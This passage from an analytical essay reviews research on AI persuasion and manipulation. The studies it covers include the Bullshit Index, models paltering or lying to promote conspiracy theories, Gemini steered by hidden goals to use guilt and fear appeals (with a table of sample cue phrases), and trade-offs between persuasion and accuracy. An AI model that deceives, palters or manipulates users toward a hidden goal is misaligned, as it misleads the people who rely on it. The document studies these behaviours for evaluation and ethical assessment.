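Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, avoid part of this dispute by measuring indifference. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, $p$. They then record whether the model claims the statement is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$) when it talks to a user. If $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$ over many statements, their Bullshit Index is

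$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|.$$

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely ones and denies the others, $r$ is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the opposite, $r$ is about −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar also keeps track of the truth. If it asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, $r$ is zero and the index is 1. The index can't score a model that asserts all four, because a correlation is undefined when the assertions don't vary, even though a speaker who asserts everything is about as indifferent to the truth as anyone can be.

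Liang and colleagues' main experiment compared the small model Llama-3-8b before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The model acted as an assistant advising shoppers about the cheapest of three products. Sometimes the information it had showed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted, sometimes that it lacked the feature, and sometimes neither.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
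|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The paper concludes that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. The model is old and small, so the percentages don't indicate how current products behave. But the stadium software also rewards whatever pleases or persuades, and the experiment shows how far such a reward can make a model's statements diverge from the information it has.

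### How true statements mislead

The case of the six studies can be worked out exactly. Suppose Elena starts with even odds on the claim that stadiums help local shops. There are ten independent studies, all equally good, and each one should either double or halve the odds. Six support the claim and four count against it. Taken together, they give

$$1 \times 2^{6} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{4} = 4,$$

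which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent confidence. If the chatbot describes only the six favourable studies, the odds become $2^6 = 64$ to 1, and Elena is about 98 percent confident. An opponent who described only the other four would leave her at 1 to 16, or about 6 percent. Neither would have said anything false.

To correct for this, Elena needs to know how many studies exist as well as that the company is biased. If she knows there are ten, she can guess that the missing four were unfavourable and work back to 80 percent. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the company has hidden four studies or forty. Stating in the message how many studies the company found is therefore more useful to her than naming the sponsor.

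The example also raises a problem for Tarsney's test, on which a message deceives Elena if it moves her further from the view she would reach after careful study. The result depends on how distance is measured. Careful study would leave her 80 percent confident, and the selection moves her from 50 percent to 98 percent. In percentage points, she goes from 30 below that view to 18 above it, so she is closer and the selection passes. In doublings of the odds, she goes from two steps below it to four above it, so she is further away and the selection fails. The second measure seems better when a decision calls for a high degree of confidence. If Elena would give up the town's last open field only if she were 90 percent sure of the benefit, the selection changes her vote.

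Leaving something out isn't always deceptive. Nobody can mention everything, and the four studies might have been badly done. A fair check is whether the company would also have left out studies of the same quality that supported the stadium.

A false identity can inflate evidence in a similar way. Suppose hearing one neighbour speak in favour of the stadium reasonably raises Elena's odds by a tenth. One neighbour takes her from 50 to 52 percent, and thirty independent neighbours would take her to about 95 percent, because $1.1^{30}$ is roughly 17. If the agency runs all thirty accounts, she has heard from one interested party thirty times, even if each post is accurate.

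*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can mislead people when it has to stay close to the truth. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. When the researchers allowed the standard GPT-4o to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points, and 22.8 percent of its checkable claims were clearly false. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, the false share fell to 5.9 percent and the rise in belief fell to 4.6 points.

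Part of that drop occurred because, in about 15 percent of conversations, the model never made a case for the conspiracy and often argued against it. When it did argue as instructed, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues call this method paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. Instructing a model to be truthful therefore helps, but much of the problem remains.

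Paltering is also hard to spot. When two researchers in the study by Jones and colleagues labelled the same conversations, their agreement on misleading statements was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For every other category it was at least 0.48. So far models seem to rarely rely on paltering alone, since only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. That could change as developers train models to avoid outright falsehoods. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training can accidentally reward subtler deception that is harder to detect.

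### What happens to accuracy when models persuade

Invented falsehoods would be a minor worry if models rarely produced them. The best evidence on how often they do comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with one of 19 models, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A model with web access then scored about 467,000 of the chatbots' claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as accurate.

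Overall, 81 percent of the claims passed. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling models to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points over a basic instruction, across models | 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
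| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information | No clear change | −2.5 points |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified as most persuasive produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent on average. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

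The last row of the table suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product and not what persuaded people. This evidence is weak because the instruction to make things up barely changed how often the model did so. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found no link between persuasion and the number of inaccurate claims after controlling for the total number of claims. This makes the agency look worse, because it could check the messages and remove the false claims with little harm to its campaign.

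Chatbots can also make more inaccurate claims when arguing for one political side than for the other. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), had chatbots argue for candidates in elections in three countries, including the 2024 contest between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Nature Asia reports that the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest in an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the models exploit imbalances in what they "know", even when instructed to be truthful.

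A campaign that gives both sides the same model and the same honest instructions may therefore still treat voters unequally. Removing the facts would have a drawback, though, because chatbots were substantially less persuasive when they had to avoid factual claims, according to the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

### Whether falsehoods persuade as well as truths

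Misleading content generated by models would matter less if people were good at resisting false arguments. Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took it alone. Others chatted with a human persuader or with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

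| Condition | Correct answers | Followed the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 45.7% |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 35.4% |

The last column makes people look more resistant to falsehood than they were. People who took the quiz alone already got 70 percent right, so many of those who "followed" a truthful persuader would have chosen that answer anyway. Compared with the solo group, Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15. People did grow warier during the quiz, with Claude's success with wrong answers falling by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline.

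Costello and colleagues also found that truth had no consistent persuasive advantage. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in conspiracies by 13.6 points when told to promote them and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against them. Participants thought the model made stronger arguments when it was promoting the conspiracy. In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14 points. The models differed because of how their developers had built them, which suggests that developers can limit how far models promote falsehoods on request.

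The advantage of true claims over false ones may depend on how confident people already are. In data from Jones and colleagues, models were about equally good at moving people towards right and wrong answers when those people started out only 50 percent confident. At 90 percent confidence, truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mostly because people who were confident and correct resisted persuasion. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which participants were unsure, so these people had little of that resistance. Many voters are similarly unsure about local questions such as the stadium's effect on shops.

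Finding out when a source has been wrong also helps. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants trusted helpful models 67 percent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 percent. Without this feedback, a model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 percent of the time. Elena will get no such feedback before she votes, because nobody can yet observe how many jobs the stadium creates.

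### Who decides what is false

Some people object that nobody can be trusted to judge truth for everyone else, because governments and companies have their own interests and experts change their minds. Jones and Bergen accept much of this and describe any working idea of truth as provisional and likely to reflect the biases of the researchers who use it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer who trains a model to be truthful first has to define truth.

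This worry applies in practice to the fact-checking in the studies above. Hackenburg and colleagues' automated checker agreed well with professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84, but even a good checker wrongly flags many claims when most are true. Suppose a checker is right 90 percent of the time on both true and false claims, and 16 percent of claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims, it correctly flags 144 false ones and wrongly flags 84 true ones, so more than a third of its flags are mistakes. Lin and colleagues used a similar procedure. If the checker is harder on one side's claims, it could account for part of the gap between left and right. The gap may still be real, but this possibility is a reason to have people from both sides check a sample of claims.

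Accusing the judge of bias also weakens true corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which corrected an economic misconception they held. The correction was 28 percent weaker when a short message first said that the model was biased against the participant's party. Encouragingly, most of the effect survived, but anyone who dislikes a correction can easily weaken it by calling the model biased.

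The objection is much stronger against a central authority that removes content than against an assessor who publishes reasons. It also applies more to some claims in the stadium example than to others. Anyone can check the closing time on the polling station's door, and the company's own forecast shows whether it believed the figure of 900 jobs. Whether stadiums help local shops is disputed, so the assessor should report the range of evidence on that question instead of a verdict.

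An assessor can often judge a speaker's conduct without settling whether a disputed claim is true. Liang and colleagues' index compares a model's claims with its own estimates, so it needs no outside judge. An assessor can similarly ask the agency what source it had for its claim about the Danish stadium. Having no source would count against the agency even if the claim were true. But a model with badly mistaken estimates can score well by reporting them faithfully. Even people agree poorly when they judge style or emphasis. When Liang and colleagues asked human raters to identify forms of bullshit such as paltering and vague qualifiers, agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

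### Whether the danger is overstated

Another objection is that misinformation is less powerful than people fear. Jones and Bergen mention that persuasive models might have little effect overall, because their messages may be no better than the best human ones or because messages from opposing sides may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that people may not want to have them outside a paid survey. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is uncertain how far those results apply to a real election.

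People may also be more careful about what they share than about what they privately come to believe, which would limit how far falsehoods spread. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After a model had argued against the conspiracy, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After Claude or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, though this could have been due to chance. The study measured stated intentions rather than real posts.

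The ten studies show why we can't rely on messages to cancel out. If everyone hears both the six favourable studies and the four unfavourable ones, everyone reaches 80 percent. If half the town hears only the six and the other half only the four, the first half reaches 98 percent and the second 6. The average is then 52 percent, almost where it started. A survey of average opinion would find almost no effect, although nobody in town holds the view that the evidence supports. Private chatbots make it easy to give different people different evidence in this way.

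Corrections are more reassuring, but people have to receive them. When Costello and colleagues used a second conversation to correct the false claims immediately, belief in the conspiracy ended up nearly 6 points below where it had begun. Most conversations get no such correction, and some of the effect can then last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

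An assessor can reasonably doubt that chatbots' falsehoods are already swinging national elections. That doubt should affect how drastic a remedy the assessor recommends. It matters less for judging whether the company acted wrongly, because telling Elena that the stadium will bring 900 jobs wrongs her even if the vote isn't close.

### Falsehoods told for a good end

Suppose a health office runs a chatbot for parents who are unsure about a new vaccine. The vaccine protects children well and gives one child in fifty a fever. The office considers having the chatbot say there are no side effects, since more parents might then agree to the vaccine. Anyone who holds, as Kant did, that lying is always wrong will reject this, but others think lying is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. They will want to know how much good the lie would do and whether telling the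 truth would do as much.

The evidence suggests that telling the truth often persuades people about as well as lying. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, models lowered belief in conspiracies by 12.1 and 12.9 points when they were allowed to lie, and by 11.0 points when they had to be accurate. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. This result may not apply to vaccines, because an accurate account of a vaccine includes the unwelcome fact that it can cause fever. But a health office that wants to justify a lie should first show that an honest chatbot has failed.

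The office should also account for the vaccinations it would lose if parents discovered the lie. Suppose an honest chatbot would persuade 11,000 of 100,000 hesitant parents and a lying one 12,000, a gain of 1,000 vaccinations. If parents discover the lie and the next campaign loses 28 percent of its effect, as ChatGPT's corrections did after an accusation of bias, the office loses about 3,100 vaccinations. On these figures, lying increases total vaccinations only if the chance of discovery is below about one in three. Because one child in fifty runs a fever, parents are almost certain to discover the lie.

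The sum leaves out the wrong done to the parents, who are deciding for their own children with information the office deliberately falsified. For the same reason, omitting the fever is hardly better than denying it. The well-meant bathroom scale that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander rejected raised a similar problem.

Lies told in emergencies are harder to judge. If a dam may fail within hours and the villagers below it have ignored every honest warning, an official who announces that it has already burst might save them, and many people would forgive that lie. It is forgivable because the danger is immediate, the official has tried telling the truth, the villagers will soon learn what happened, and a named person will answer for it. Routine health campaigns have none of these features. A chatbot also makes the lie harder to contain, since it may repeat the announcement to everyone who asks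 until somebody changes its instructions.

The researchers in this section have spread falsehoods for a good end. Costello and colleagues had models argue for conspiracy theories that were overwhelmingly false, and Jones and colleagues had models defend wrong answers. The safeguards were unusually strong. Jones and colleagues got approval from an ethics board and warned participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception. Costello and colleagues told participants afterwards where the model had misled them and corrected its claims one by one. The health office could hardly use the same safeguards, because parents who had to agree in advance to receive some false advice about vaccines would have little reason to ask for its advice.

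## Measuring manipulative behaviour and its effects

Before releasing a general-purpose model, developers can use a sample of its conversations to measure how often it uses manipulative cues (*propensity*) and how far it changes what people believe or do (*efficacy*). Manipulative cues are recognisable tactics, such as an appeal to guilt.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both manipulative behaviour and its effects for Gemini 3 Pro, the company's own model. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, personal finance and health, where bad advice can be harmful.

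### What the participants did

A British participant in the policy experiment might have read a proposal to let the police use live facial recognition in public places and rated their support for it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions.

- Explicit steering: the participant chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
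- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent information.
- No AI: the participant turned over cards on a screen with short arguments on them.

The cards favoured one side too, so the experiments compare a chatbot with something like a campaign leaflet, not with an absence of influence.

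Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated the proposal again and could act on their view by signing a petition and by giving up part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. Everyone had to watch a video and pass a quiz about the deception before leaving.

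Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. A *flip* means crossing the midpoint of the scale to the side that the model or the cards favoured. People who already leaned that way, or who started at exactly 50, could only count as *strengthened*, and only if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who goes from 40 to 15 counts as strengthened, because halfway from 40 to 0 is 20. These cut-offs make the results easy to tabulate but lose a lot of information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 5 to 49 doesn't count as a change.

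### Counting the cues

The researchers looked for eight cues, which they chose from El-Sayed and colleagues' map of mechanisms after consulting outside experts. The examples show how each might appear in the stadium campaign.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "You'd be letting down every child in this town." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without a stadium, gangs will take over the high street." |
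| Othering and maligning | "The only people against it are snobs who hate football." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe anything the local paper prints." |
| Doubt in one's perception | "You liked the plan last week. Are you sure you're remembering properly?" |
| False promise | "Vote yes and your house will double in value." |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone else on your street is voting yes." |
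| False urgency or scarcity | "No one will ever make this town another offer." |

A second language model marked the cues in every response from the policy conversations. Propensity is the share of responses with at least one cue. It was 30.3 percent when the instructions asked for manipulation and 8.8 percent when they only gave a goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering were the most common cues.

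A per-response rate can understate how likely a user is to encounter a cue. If each response independently had an 8.8 percent chance of containing a cue, a user who read five responses would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one ($1 - 0.912^5 \approx 0.37$). The real figure is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in particular conversations, but it is still well above 8.8 percent.

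The judge was right 94.8 percent of the time on clear examples that university professors had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57.3 percent of the time on harder ones. When experts labelled a few of the harder examples, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with ordinary raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akbulut and colleagues count this in the judge's favour, but both figures are close to chance. People may not share a precise idea of when a fair warning becomes an appeal to fear.

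These errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent, since the same judge assessed both sets of conversations. The judge also doesn't flag every response. In a separate set of conversations with simulated participants, it found cues in only 1.9 percent of responses when the model was instructed to help the person decide. The difference between the conditions is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

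Gemini concealed its goal in both conditions, so on the hidden-influence test nearly every response, however polite, was part of an attempt at manipulation. The 8.8 percent figure is therefore not the share of responses that were manipulative. The eight cues would also miss the match-day message for lonely newcomers, because its wording contains none of them.

### How an odds ratio works

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who don't. The table covers participants in the finance experiments who at first preferred a fund and then received arguments against it from the model or the cards.

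| Condition | Switched funds | Did not switch | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 327 | 175 | 327 ÷ 175 = 1.869 |
| Cards only | 153 | 282 | 153 ÷ 282 = 0.543 |

The odds ratio is $1.869 / 0.543 \approx 3.44$. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards, and a ratio below 1 that it did worse. People were less than twice as likely to switch after talking to the chatbot (65 percent) as after reading the cards (35 percent). The odds ratio is much larger than this because odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an event is common.

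The next table gives all twelve comparisons with the cards. The first number in each cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. An asterisk means that those two conditions differed significantly.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
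| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Explicit steering had a significantly larger effect on only three of the twelve outcomes, and on none in public policy. The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so only those experiments have both scores. In them, asking for manipulation more than tripled the rate of cues but did not detectably increase influence.

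A small gain could still have gone undetected. Of the policy participants who could count as strengthened, 56.2 percent did under explicit steering and 55.1 percent did under non-explicit steering. With this number of participants, the true difference could plausibly range from about 4 percentage points in favour of non-explicit steering to 6 in favour of explicit steering.

A low odds ratio can mean that the chatbot was weak or that the cards it was compared with were effective, and the health results suggest both. When Gemini was given only a goal to pursue, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to its safeguards on medical topics.

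Results from one country also didn't carry over reliably to another. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act, so a survey of opinions alone would have given the wrong impression of their behaviour.

### What "persuasive efficacy" leaves unclear

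Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of effects "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to manipulative cues, fair arguments or both. For example, one participant might turn against facial recognition after learning that it has led to the arrest of innocent people, and another because the chatbot invented a frightening story. Each change of opinion counts as one flip, although only the second gives a reason to call the effect manipulative.

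The comparison between the two steered conditions comes closest to isolating the effect of the manipulation. It isn't a clean test, because one version of the instructions asked for the cues, while the other didn't and also forbade deception.

The researchers looked for a more direct link by comparing conversations with and without each cue. People were less likely to change their minds in the model's favour when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. But a model may appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, so this result doesn't show that guilt is ineffective. To test whether it works, researchers would have to add guilt appeals to some conversations at random.

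A single combined score would hide these distinctions. If an evaluator multiplied the rate of manipulative cues by the size of the effect, a chatbot that bullied thousands of residents without changing anyone's vote would score zero, and so would an honest chatbot that convinced half the town. Yet the first chatbot needs new instructions, while the second may need no changes.

Testing a model as its developer released it can also underestimate what a determined sponsor could do with it. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent through further training and 27 percent through instructions. The developer needs to test separately how the model behaves by default and what it can do when someone tries to make it more persuasive.

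### Treating every change of mind as manipulation

Some evaluations don't separate the two scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), gives persuasion and manipulation a single definition. It mentions unfair influence as an especially worrying case, but states that a significant opinion shift "indicates successful persuasion and manipulation".

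The scoring is looser still, because any movement in the intended direction counts as a success. On this measure, ten recent models had success rates between 82.2 and 98.8 percent when they tried to reverse an attitude. In a second test, they tried to change a vote and had success rates between 65.3 and 94.4 percent. The targets in both of these new tests were other language models, not people. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate in the first test and the highest in the second, so the ranking of models depends on the task.

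If the researchers applied this protocol to Elena, the accurate argument about rent and queues would count as successful manipulation if it moved her by even one point. A guilt appeal that only annoyed her would not appear in the results. The test does give some idea of how much influence a model might have over other models, which matters when software agents negotiate or vote on someone's behalf. But calling that influence manipulation assumes what an ethical assessment has to determine, which is whether the influence is manipulative.

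The same assumption affects the remedy. Liu and colleagues trained two models to resist persuasion and reduced their average shift in opinion by 62 and 49 percent. The training rewarded a model for keeping its stance on topics where it held strong views. That should protect it from tricks, but it may also make it less likely to accept a good argument.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically test the most harmful forms of manipulation on them. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test cases, avoids these problems by having a language model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios and tests 13 models on it. GPT-4o plays a user with an assigned personality who brings a problem, such as a difficult purchase, to the model being tested. That model has a private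 instruction describing its objective. After four exchanges, GPT-4o also scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

The tested model has to write down its reasoning before each reply, and the judge reads both. The reasoning could expose a plan that is not apparent from the reply, though it may not reflect what produced the answer. The total score is harder to interpret because it is a plain sum, so a model that scores 10 on three strategies gets the same total as one that scores 2 on all fifteen.

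DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 scored highest, each averaging more than 30 points. These models also rank highly for general ability, but so does GPT-5.4, which scored lower. Yue and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4's training or safety constraints may explain its lower score. If so, developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

CogManip also measures how well a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, maintains independent judgement. This resistance fell steeply as the manipulation score rose, with a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. Averaging many conversations can make the relationship look stronger than it is within individual conversations. Emotional blackmail was the tactic most closely linked to the simulated user giving way. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with people, however,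 appeals to guilt were associated with less change of mind. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast is a good reason not to use simulated users to predict how people will react.

Simulated users can also distort measurements of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the rate of manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent under explicit steering and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering. They think this happened because the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones and the tested model responded to that difference.

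*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* scores only whether a model tries to persuade someone of something harmful, not whether it succeeds. It argues that simulations can't reliably represent people's beliefs and an attempt that fails in a test might still sway someone more vulnerable. Scoring attempts alone seems right for terrorist recruitment, since developers shouldn't need to know how often a model succeeds at it before deciding to prevent it.

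### Models against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence that models can out-persuade skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

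The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change compared with control | Models' advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
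| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, though this may have been due to chance. The gap closed completely when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. A model normally sent 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

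In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the model Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, but the result shows that the model's advantage extends beyond survey answers.

None of this establishes that the models manipulated anyone. The researchers didn't count manipulative cues, and they instructed the models to provide information, which sounds like rational persuasion. But rational persuasion requires that people can examine the reasons they receive. An unconstrained model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, roughly one every 23 seconds, and hardly anyone can examine reasons at that speed. The UK AI Security Institute has also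 suggested that models may turn to weaker material once they run out of reliable facts. An assessor could reasonably treat the volume of claims as a warning sign, although it isn't one of the eight cues.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation. A conversation the evening before a vote could therefore matter far more than the same conversation a year earlier.

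### Whether the effects appear outside experiments

If any campaign or intelligence agency can use an AI that persuades better than the best humans, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of such effects in real life and concludes that success in studies hasn't carried over.

One explanation is that researchers pay people for their attention, while a campaign has the harder task of finding them and holding their interest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part for this reason. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional means. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade between about 13,000 and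 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the cost of writing the messages alone would suggest.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

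Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. This counts strongly against the idea that a chatbot could slowly change its users' views without their noticing. There is also a problem for anyone who judges influence only by its results, because hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect than open persuasion, even though it is more objectionable.

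Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, adds that participants bring a certain trust to these experiments. If models began to spread lies, people would trust them less and the models would become less persuasive. That may well happen in the long run, but it offers little protection to people misled before the lies are discovered.

The lack of evidence of effects also may not mean that there are none, because campaigns have only recently begun to use these systems. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages before the November midterm elections, to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. It does not show that the messages work.

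Small effects are also very hard to detect. Suppose a campaign changes the vote by one percentage point in an evenly divided electorate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by comparing the votes of two random groups, a researcher would need about 39,000 people in each. Knowing people's earlier views would reduce that number, but outsiders rarely have this information, and they can't see who received which private messages. If they see no effect, that is good evidence that there wasn't an enormous one, but only weak evidence that the vote didn't change by a point or two.

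Whether a small change matters depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose the stadium vote has 8,000 voters and Kalla's results apply there. If 400 residents agreed to an open conversation with the chatbot, a 21-point change would produce 84 extra yes votes. If all 8,000 voters used an assistant that quietly favoured the stadium, a one-point change would produce 80. An assessor looking only at the effect per person would dismiss the assistant as harmless, although it could decide a close vote almost as easily as the chatbot.

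## Weighing the wrong against consent, disclosure and good purposes

Suppose an assessor finds that the stadium chatbot's guilt appeal was manipulative and that it changed some votes. The property company might accept both findings and still deny that it did anything seriously wrong. It might argue that residents chose to open the chat, that they knew they were talking to a machine, and that the stadium will be good for them. To judge these excuses, the assessor needs some idea of what makes manipulation wrong.

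### How strong the objection is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who could manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is *absolutely* wrong, he must not do it, whatever the consequences. Few people accept that. If it is wrong *pro tanto*, the lives he would save can outweigh the wrong, but he still has a reason to prefer an honest method that would work equally well. If it is only *presumptively* wrong, the situation may cancel the objection completely, leaving him no moral reason to look for another method. Marcia Baron combines the presumptive and pro tanto views. She would say that a feint in football isn't wrong, because misdirection is part of the game. Where nothing cancels the presumption, she would say that manipulation is wrong but that other reasons may outweigh the wrong.

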